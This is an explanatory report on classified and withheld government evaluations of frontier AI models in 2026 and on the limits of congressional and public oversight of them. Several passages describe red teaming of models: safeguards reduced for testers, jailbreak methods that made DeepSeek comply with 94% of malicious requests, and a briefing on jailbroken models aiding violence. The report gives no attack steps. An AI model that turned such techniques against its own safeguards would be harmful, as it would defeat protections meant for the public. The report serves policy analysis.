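# Public and legislative accountability for classified evaluations of frontier AI models

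## What is a classified evaluation of an AI model, and why is it secret?

A classified evaluation is a test of an AI model whose methods, data or results are secret under a government's national security rules. Governments run these tests on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mainly to find out whether someone could use the models to make a weapon or break into computer systems. American officials have run them since at least 2024. Most of the public and most outside scientists cannot read the findings they have to rely on, and the company that built the model can read only part of them.

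For example, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a 212-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. One paragraph of five sentences covers nuclear and radiological weapons. In it, Anthropic says that it does not test its models for nuclear risks itself and relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA has evaluated Claude models under a partnership dating from February 2024. Anthropic does not publish the results, and the NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance". The system card for the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, contains the same paragraph almost word for word. A reader who compares the two cards cannot tell whether the risk rose in the nine months between them, or whether the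 NNSA tested Opus 4.6 before its release.

### What an evaluation measures

Evaluators want to know what a model can help a person do. In automated tests, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, and software scores the results. In red teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift trial compares how well people perform with the model to how well others perform with only the internet. The difference is called "uplift".

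Anthropic used several of these methods on Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, and published the results. Specialists in chemical and biological defence rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts could supply). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

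Publishing this much detail lets outsiders challenge the result. In one trial of Opus 4.6, experts wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have taken an average below 1.8 as a warning that the model was too helpful. It disclosed that it had lowered this threshold from 4.5, which made the warning harder to trigger. Readers can see that the change did not affect the result, because the groups using Claude averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds. They can also see that these groups had three days for the task, while those in the previous model's trial had four, which weakens any comparison between the two. Nobody outside the NNSA and its partners can check the nuclear tests in this way.

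### Classification, trade secrecy and plain silence

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets out the main American rules on classification. It has three levels, based on the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, which is an official finding, after a background investigation, that the government can trust that person with secrets up to a given level. The person also needs a "need to know", meaning that the official who holds the document must judge that the person requires it for government work. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for submarine work is not entitled on that basis to read the NNSA's findings about Claude. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency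 or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment, but an outsider who cannot see the document has trouble telling whether they have obeyed.

Nuclear weapons information has its own secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act classes information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and about the production of the material inside them, as Restricted Data. Unless the government has declassified it, such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it and whether or not an official has marked it. A model trained entirely on public text could in principle write a passage that meets this definition, and the uncleared employee who prompted it would then be looking at Restricted Data. Courts have never settled how far the law binds private citizens in that position, but the risk gives companies an obvious reason to leave nuclear testing to the NNSA.

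Unlike classification, trade confidentiality protects a company's commercial interest, and the company can waive it. Officials who receive confidential material usually cannot, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose it without legal authority. Much other information stays private only because whoever holds it has chosen not to publish it. In one case that involved no government secret, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card, partly because Anthropic had used internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods.

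"Withheld finding" is the broader term for any result kept from the public, whatever the reason. The reason determines whom to ask for it, since only the government can release a classified result, while a company can release its own trade secrets whenever it chooses. The nuclear paragraph in the Claude cards seems to mix the two reasons. The NNSA withholds the detailed results to protect nuclear information. But Anthropic already has the "high-level metrics" and does not explain whether the NNSA forbids it to publish them or it chooses not to.

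### How a test runs

The developer first gives testers the model, usually in more than one version. Commercial models have safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. Developers supply versions with these safeguards reduced or removed, because a tester who got only refusals would learn about the safeguards but little about what the model can do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving American and British government testers everything from unprotected models to fully protected ones, along with internal documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had failed.

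Testers cannot type secret questions into a commercial service, where the company could read them, so the model has to be moved into a classified environment. For the NNSA tests, Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which first reported the tests in November 2024. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in a top secret environment before.

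In a classified evaluation, specialists with security clearances try to get dangerous help from an AI model. NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such work can take months, but the Commerce Department's testing centre had one week to assess the hacking ability of Opus 4.6. It set the model hundreds of challenges and had it help human specialists with real tasks.

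Afterwards the agency writes up what it found. A classified report carries the level of its most secret part, so a single paragraph of weapons detail can keep most readers from seeing any of the report unless someone prepares a version without it. What the agency can share with the developer therefore depends on how it writes up the results. Anthropic has described how this worked in the nuclear case. After a year of red teaming, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to have it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. The two sides tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts, because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic would not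 share its users' conversations. In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, but in real use it flagged some innocent conversations about events in the Middle East.

The tests led to a working safeguard, which counts in favour of the arrangement. But the published percentages describe only the classifier. They don't cover what the NNSA's staff managed to get out of Claude in the year before, which is what a legislator weighing the danger would want to know.

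### Who does the testing

Much of the American work passes through a small office in the Commerce Department that has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By October 12 the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center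 for AI safety* (2026).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre's remit as leading "unclassified evaluations". For secret work, the centre depends on agencies that hold the secrets, which it meets through a taskforce it chairs called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* of November 2024 lists the founding members as the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. An evaluation run this way may have several owners, and if the Commerce Department is asked about a nuclear or cyber result, it may well answer that the result belongs to another agency.

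Two of those agencies matter most. The NNSA, within the Energy Department, knows enough about nuclear weapons to judge whether a model's answers about them are right. The National Security Agency (NSA), within the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, so it is the natural agency to judge a model's hacking ability. Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409 has also given the NSA's director a formal role in deciding which models are dangerous enough for special handling.

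The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for Britain, including American ones such as Opus 4.6. It has close ties to the secret services. AISI has listed on its advisory board a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

The American system expanded on May 5, 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024, which continued on updated terms, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new agreements let officials test models before and after public release. Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security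 Testing*, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

NIST's announcement mentions secrecy only briefly, stating that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* goes further, stating that the models will undergo testing in such environments. NIST's wording permits classified tests but doesn't specify how many of the tests will be classified.

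### The case for secrecy

A good test of dangerous knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge, because the grader needs correct answers to mark the model's. A set of hard questions about weapon design, with correct answers, comes close to being a manual. Anthropic's Claude 4 card uses the term "information hazards" for knowledge that can do harm simply by existing or becoming known. It also describes a test designed to avoid this hazard. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, so that nobody had to write down anything lethal. Anthropic called the questions at best "weak proxies" for weapons work and could not decide what score should count as a pass. In a classified test, evaluators can ask about weapons directly. On this argument, secrecy produces better evidence than openness would and makes the public safer, even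 though the public never sees the evidence.

Results are hazardous in another way. An attacker who reads that a model gives good advice on a particular step towards a weapon learns which model to steal or trick, and what to ask it. A foreign government may also learn which pieces of knowledge American weapons scientists consider decisive. The danger is immediate in cyber testing. During its week with Opus 4.6, CAISI found previously unknown flaws in open and closed source software, and undertook to report them to the maintainers. If it had published them at once, criminals could have used them before a fix was ready.

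Another reason for secrecy is to encourage companies to be candid with testers. The testing agreements are voluntary, so a company that expected its weaknesses to be published could send testers a well-protected model and little documentation, or nothing. Under confidentiality, Anthropic gave government testers its list of known vulnerabilities and live readings from its filters, and was in daily contact with them at critical times. The testers found ways around the safeguards that led the company to restructure part of its defences. This is Anthropic's own account, and no one has compared it with testing without confidentiality, but the testers would plausibly have found less with less access.

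These reasons are serious, and the first is enough to rule out publishing every result, but they do not all justify the same amount of secrecy. A recipe stays dangerous for as long as it works, which for nuclear weapons means decades. Once users have installed the fix for a software flaw, most of the danger has passed. In September 2025, Anthropic published an outline of the weaknesses that government testers had found, at least some of which had already been fixed. The need for candour justifies protecting what a developer shares in confidence, but it is a weaker reason to hide an agency's overall judgement of whether the model is safe to release.

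### Method, result and existence

A test's method, its result, and the fact that it took place can each be kept secret separately. Officials have withheld some and released others, in different combinations.

| Test | Did it take place? | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA tests of Claude | Public for Claude 3 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet; unclear for Opus 4.6 | Red teaming in a secure setting; no further detail | Not published |
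| CAISI cyber test of Opus 4.6 | Public | Length, number of challenges and general approach public | New software flaws found; no scores |
| Anthropic's virus protocol trial of Opus 4.6 | Public | Largely public | Public, with scores |
| CAISI evaluations up to May 2026 | A total of more than 40, without a list | Published for some models, such as DeepSeek's | Published for some models, such as DeepSeek's |

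The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to an evaluation's methods and results. It is harder to justify hiding the fact that an evaluation took place. The best argument for doing so is commercial and applies only until a model is released: CAISI has tested models that remain unreleased, and naming them would reveal a company's plans. After release, disclosing that the NNSA tested a named model, when it did so and for how many weeks would tell a weapon-maker almost nothing useful.

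Knowing that a classified test took place would do a lot to help anyone trying to hold the testers or the developer to account. Accountability here means being able to learn what the testers did and found, question the people responsible, and impose a consequence if the answers are bad, such as cutting a budget, delaying a release or changing the law. Someone can have one of these powers without the others. Anthropic receives a little of what the NNSA learns, can question NNSA staff, and can hold back a model. Congress can change the law and the budget, but it needs to know what to ask about. A legislator who knows that a test took place can demand the report or ask that a cleared colleague read it. Without that knowledge, the legislator has no particular document to request and no way to notice that a model went on sale untested.

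## What did the United States close to the public in 2026?

Until June 2026, a legislator who wanted to question the government's AI testers could start from the reports that CAISI posted on NIST's website. Over the next few months, the Trump administration set up a classified process for testing AI models' hacking ability, based on a presidential order, and stopped CAISI's reports through an instruction that officials gave in private. It also finished a set of unclassified rules, which it chose not to release and showed only to some companies.

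### What CAISI had published

By early June 2026, CAISI had published only a handful of reports on particular models, according to NIST's list of the centre's output. Most of the other entries are guidance, agreements and papers on method. NIST said in May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and some accounts have mistaken this for the number published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for instance, credits the centre with a "public track record" of more than forty.

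The earliest of these reports describe tests that the centre ran with its British counterpart before the models went on sale. After the office became CAISI in 2025, its main reports on named models covered Chinese ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the first of these on September 30, 2025. CAISI had compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In December, the centre judged another Chinese model to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's, according to NIST's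 *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on May 1, 2026, included many details that outsiders could check. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI ran nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind. The report listed the scores for each benchmark. On 285 difficult hacking exercises, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46% and V4 Pro solved 32%. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from part of the set.

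CAISI also explained the statistics behind its overall ranking. Under its method, each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. On the published scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds were roughly twelve times as high.

CAISI published the scores for two of the nine benchmarks even though their questions are not public. Neither benchmark dealt with weapons, though, and a programming score reveals less than a score for work with pathogens might.

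These later reports contained little about the dangers of unreleased American models, because CAISI was already keeping most of those findings private. They included American models mainly for comparison, after release. So the halt in June cut off a checkable comparison of models that people were already using, rather than regular public findings about the next dangerous model.

### The notice that disappeared in May

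In the first sign of a change, the announcement of that month's testing agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by May 11 (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Reuters). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

*‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold's August report for CNN, cites unnamed sources who said the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an order the president planned to sign. The administration was then arguing over who should test AI models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, describes a sharp split, which one unnamed source called a "knife fight", between Commerce officials and national security aides over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role.

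Both sides had a reasonable case. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, considered it sensible to use the intelligence agencies' knowledge of hacking, but argued that they should not be in charge of the whole job because the NSA is not the place to look for expertise on biological and chemical weapons. CAISI had a head start in building the staff and equipment for testing models.

The deletion hid almost nothing because the press had already reported the agreements, but it showed that the White House could remove an official statement about testing without giving a public reason.

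### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, to build a new system. The departments were the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult the Commerce Department through the head of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

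Clause (a) requires "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The process covers only hacking ability, so officials who wanted to classify a finding about biological or nuclear weapons would have to rely on other rules. The same officials must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The clause then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Grammatically, the phrase best fits the choice of threshold. Whoever sets the threshold largely decides which models are covered, but clause (b) leaves the finding on an individual model to "the Federal Government" without naming an official.

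Agencies are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order includes no standard for what is appropriate, no deadline and no way to appeal. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) interprets the clause as leaving that decision, too, to the NSA's director, who would then decide whether a company learns how its own model scored. Section 3 does not require anyone to report to Congress or the public.

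The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that, as a result, a developer may be unable to tell in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. Outsiders will also be unable to comment on the criteria, the firm noted, although they usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

Clause (b) tells the officials to design the voluntary framework together with developers. Under it, a developer can do three things:

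- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Under the second item, the government could get a model up to 30 days before the developer gives it to a selected group, such as banks. Press reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, which suggests a month of testing before the public gets the model. But 30 days is a maximum, so two days of access would satisfy the wording. The order also sets no interval between the selected group's access and general release. If a group of banks were due to get a model on September 1, the government could have it from August 2, and general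 release might follow on September 2 or in October. An earlier draft reportedly had a window of 90 days.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, among other things. These requirements add a layer of secrecy separate from classification. The order does not specify who must keep what confidential. The framework might forbid officials to publish a company's test results, forbid the company to publish them, or do neither, and only someone who has read it can know which.

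Clause (c) bars any reading of section 3 that authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under this section, a developer can therefore refuse to take part, or take part and still release its model regardless of what the testers find.

That same month, however, the government used another of its powers. Through export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos model and the public version, Fable. Officials feared that users could get round the safeguards. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar called this the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for public use, but said few specifics were known. According to Gold,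 Anthropic replied that the government's actions were overblown and had no basis in technical facts. The two sides later settled the matter and the models returned, but outsiders had very little evidence to judge who was right.

In section 3, the word "classified" applies to the benchmarking process. Clause (b) does not make the framework itself secret. But as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* noted, nothing requires the government to publish it.

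### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. It identified the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. CNN's sources later described a broader instruction to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies. Neither account quotes a written instruction, so the exact scope is uncertain.

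The reason reported at the time was growing concern that advanced models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but her statement neither confirmed nor explained the instruction.

The reported concern is real, but it applies poorly to the reports CAISI had been publishing. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and an attacker who wants to know how well it hacks can test it. It is hard to see what a foreign government would gain from the model's mathematics scores.

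A better argument, which none of the quoted officials made, is that publishing scores could help expose the secret threshold. If CAISI published hacking scores for every leading American model, and it became known which of them the NSA treated as covered, an outsider could estimate where the threshold lies. A developer could then tune a model to fall just below it. That would justify withholding some hacking scores for American models, but not stopping everything else.

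Critics objected mainly to the loss of a public good. Senator Budd, a Republican, argued that open findings help other researchers and asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. Some government officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the Journal's report.

The instruction was supposed to be temporary, but the pause continued for months after the order's August 1 deadline. On November 8, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. In its May report, published less than six weeks before the Journal's story, CAISI had promised to release a fuller account of its ranking method "in the near future".

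### The voluntary framework

The White House announced on August 3 that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, White House staff went over the framework with invited companies. Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the text and would give details only to participating companies. The White House declined to comment.

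*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework has therefore been withheld without anyone publicly claiming a national security ground. Trade secrecy does not obviously cover it either, since general terms that apply to every developer are not any one company's secret. Some passages might deserve protection, such as instructions for moving a model safely into a government computer, but officials could black those out and publish the rest.

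Defenders of the administration told CNN that it was trying to stay flexible, because fixed rules for such a fast-moving technology could soon be out of date. That is a fair reason to keep the framework voluntary and easy to change, but a weak reason to keep it private, since a government can revise a published document as often as it likes.

The secrecy has drawbacks for people who have no interest in weapons or hacking. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would leave out some models that anyone can download. This exemption could be a sensible saving of effort or a serious gap, depending on how the text defines those models, but outsiders cannot read the definition. Allied governments also lacked information, and in August it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as a trusted partner.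 The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not reply to Axios.

Smaller developers complain that the secrecy puts them at a commercial disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan its product launches around them, while a rival that hasn't must guess what they require. The disadvantage would grow if Ropes & Gray is right that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expected practice, because companies could then be judged against standards they have never seen.

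The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Who CAISSI answers to

On October 12 Reuters relayed a report from the news site The Information that the White House would also take a more direct part in running the centre, by then renamed CAISSI. According to the report, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

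A senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April to help manage the centre. This complicates the story of a turf war because, if true, the White House was already involved in managing CAISI before the notice disappeared in May, and at least one of the centre's managers helped to order the halt in June.

The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former government officials who also asked not to be named, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report "informally" to a White House office. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change but differ slightly on its form, since moving three people to a new office is more than an informal arrangement. The centre remains part of the Commerce Department, so someone who asks the department why a report has not appeared may now be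 asking officials who did not make the decision.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's work and that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Published reports would offer some evidence of whether findings had been politicised, because readers could compare them with those of Britain's testers or the companies themselves. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI and instead pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

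### Who can see what

Some of these events are better documented than others. The order is a public document, anyone could see that the May notice was gone, and the White House announced that the framework was final. Unnamed people disclosed the instruction to stop publishing, the reasons for it, the plan to keep the framework private and the new reporting lines. The table shows the situation in autumn 2026. Its middle column is partly inference, because the framework's terms on disclosure are not public.

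| Subject | Public | Known only to participants | Known only to cleared officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for early access | The text of EO 14409 | The voluntary framework | Any classified guidance that goes with it |
| Benchmarks and threshold | That they exist and concern hacking ability | Whatever agencies share "as appropriate" | The tests and the threshold |
| Covered frontier models | No official list | Probably each developer's own result | The full list |
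| Trusted partners | How the order provides for choosing them | The names, at least in part | Any classified reasons for a choice |
| CAISSI's evaluations | Reports up to May 2026, and a total of more than 40 by then | Findings that the centre shares with a developer | Classified results; officials also hold unclassified results that they have not released |

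## What can Congress find out?

Members of Congress can read classified documents and their committees can demand them, so Congress has a better chance than anyone else outside the executive branch of checking a classified AI evaluation. But it usually has to ask, because the main law that requires officials to disclose classified information without being asked covers "intelligence activities", and many tests of AI models probably don't qualify.

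### The duty to inform

The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of American intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned (50 U.S.C. 3091). The next section puts a similar duty on the heads of the agencies involved, and requires them to give either committee any material it requests on those activities. Agency heads may withhold some detail to protect very sensitive sources and methods, but they may not refuse a request merely because the material is classified. The Act sets no penalty for officials who fail to inform the committees.

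Whether this duty covers an AI evaluation depends on who ran it and why. The Act does not fully define "intelligence activities", but its description of "intelligence" includes foreign intelligence (information about foreign governments, organisations and people) and counterintelligence (which deals with foreign spying). A hacking score for a model built in San Francisco does not clearly fit either category, because it is information about an American product.

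There is still a fair case that an NSA test counts. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and one obvious reason for it to measure a model's hacking ability is that foreign governments might use or steal the model. The intelligence committees also already legislate on the subject. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the Senate Intelligence Committee approved in May, would give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center a role in testing models before release. But the NSA's director could describe the tests under EO 14409 as part of the agency's other job, protecting government networks.

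The same bill would make it easier to argue that the duty does not apply. Section 609 would limit "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Current law says only that the term includes them. Five Republican members, including Senator Budd, said they wanted to keep the agencies out of purely domestic work. They did not discuss AI tests, but an official could cite the narrower definition as another reason not to report a test of an American model that involved no foreigners.

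The duty probably does not apply to a Commerce Department test. CAISI is not one of the 18 intelligence agencies, and NIST describes its evaluations as unclassified. But the Act covers intelligence activities that one agency carries out on another's behalf, so the duty might apply to a test that CAISI ran for the NSA, though almost certainly not to CAISI's ordinary work with developers.

Nuclear evaluations of AI models come under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act. It requires the energy secretary to keep the committees that oversee the Energy Department fully and currently informed of its activities, whether or not they involve intelligence. Those activities should include the NNSA's tests of Claude. On paper, Congress therefore has a clearer right to information about nuclear evaluations than about any others, although the public knows the least about them.

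### Five agencies and their committees

Outside the intelligence committees, members oversee AI testing through whichever agency their own committee covers. The table lists the main ones.

| Agency | Part in AI testing | House committees | Senate committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISSI | Agreements with developers; unclassified tests | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
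| NNSA | Nuclear tests | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| NSA | Classified cyber benchmarks and the threshold | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services |
| CISA | Joint design of the process under EO 14409 | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Treasury | Joint design of the process under EO 14409 | Financial Services; Ways and Means | Finance; Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |

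The appropriations committees, which write the spending bills, have a different subcommittee for each of the five.

Congressional committees could each get accurate answers about a model's tests without any of them learning whether the government as a whole thought the model safe to release. Suppose a company gives CAISI an unreleased model. CAISI runs unclassified tests, the NSA runs classified tests of the model's hacking ability, and the NNSA runs classified tests for nuclear risks. The House Science Committee can summon CAISI's director, who can truthfully answer that the hacking result belongs to the NSA. The House Intelligence Committee can get that result, but it does not oversee CAISI and may never learn whether the unclassified tests had similar results. The Armed Services committees can ask the NNSA what it found without knowing that CAISI tested the model at all.

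The Senate Intelligence Committee has complained of a similar gap in space, where it says barriers between secret military programmes and secret intelligence programmes "impede oversight". Its remedy is an annual joint briefing by the heads of the spy satellite agency and the Space Force, with all the relevant secrets open to the committee. An equivalent for AI would be a joint briefing by CAISSI, the NSA and the NNSA.

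### What members may read and repeat

Members of Congress can see classified material without a security clearance because of the office they hold, although agencies and committee chairs can limit what they show to members of other committees. Congressional aides do need clearances. Few hold the highest ones, and most of those who do are on committee staffs rather than the staffs of individual members. So a member who hears a technical briefing on a model's hacking ability may have nobody to talk to afterwards who understands it and is allowed to discuss it.

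Members read the most secret documents in guarded rooms and normally have to leave their notes there. They are not allowed to tell voters, reporters or uncleared aides what they learned. The Constitution does protect them from prosecution for what they say during legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. But the House and the Senate can punish their own members for leaks, even by expulsion, and an agency may stop sharing information with a committee that it thinks will leak it.

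A dispute in May 2026 shows what this means for a member who objects to a secret activity. Senator Ron Wyden filed two amendments to the classified annex of the intelligence bill, which covers activities kept secret from the public. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the committee's deadline, and the committee rejected his appeal by nine votes to eight. Wyden answered that he had filed five days ahead, and that in more than 25 years he could not recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment. He and Senator Martin Heinrich then said publicly that the activities concerned them, without saying what the activities were. Nothing connects the activities with AI, but the public would have read the same statement if they had involved an AI model.

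Any senator may read the annex, subject to the committee's rules. It could contain instructions on AI testing that no outsider knows of.

The Senate does have a procedure for publishing secrets against the executive branch's wishes. It is in section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1976, and it works like this:

1. The committee votes that disclosing a piece of information would serve the public interest. If the executive branch wants it kept secret, the committee notifies the Senate's leaders and the president.
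2. The president has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure.
3. If he doesn't object, the committee may publish. If he does, the committee or the two party leaders acting together can refer the matter to the full Senate.
4. The Senate debates in closed session, then votes in the open. It can approve disclosure of all or part of the information, refuse it, or leave the decision to the committee.

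There is no public record of the Senate overruling a president in this way. The House has a similar rule. Its intelligence committee used that rule in 2018 to release a Republican memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but President Trump favoured the release.

The procedure is probably most useful as a threat for AI findings, because an agency that expected the committee to publish might prefer to write its own unclassified summary. But the threat is credible only with a majority, and Republicans held nine of the committee's 17 seats in 2026. Section 8 also applies only to information that the Intelligence Committee holds, so the Senate Commerce Committee could not use it to publish what it learned from CAISSI.

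### Briefings, a demonstration and a letter

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The companies described their new models with strong hacking abilities, GPT-5.4-Cyber and Mythos Preview, and what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, thought such meetings helped ensure that "Congress is asking the right questions".

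The same week, members got a more alarming presentation on AI models that people had manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. They saw how these models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative Andy Ogles told reporters afterwards that most of it was easy to obtain and that Congress was "light years behind".

In May, Anthropic executives demonstrated to members of the same committee how Mythos finds and reasons through software flaws. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* quotes an aide who called it one of the first live demonstrations to Congress. The members also asked about the company's relations with the government, including its legal dispute with the Defense Department and whether the dispute was affecting agencies such as CISA, which reportedly lacked full access to the model. That question was useful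 for oversight and did not depend on any secret test result.

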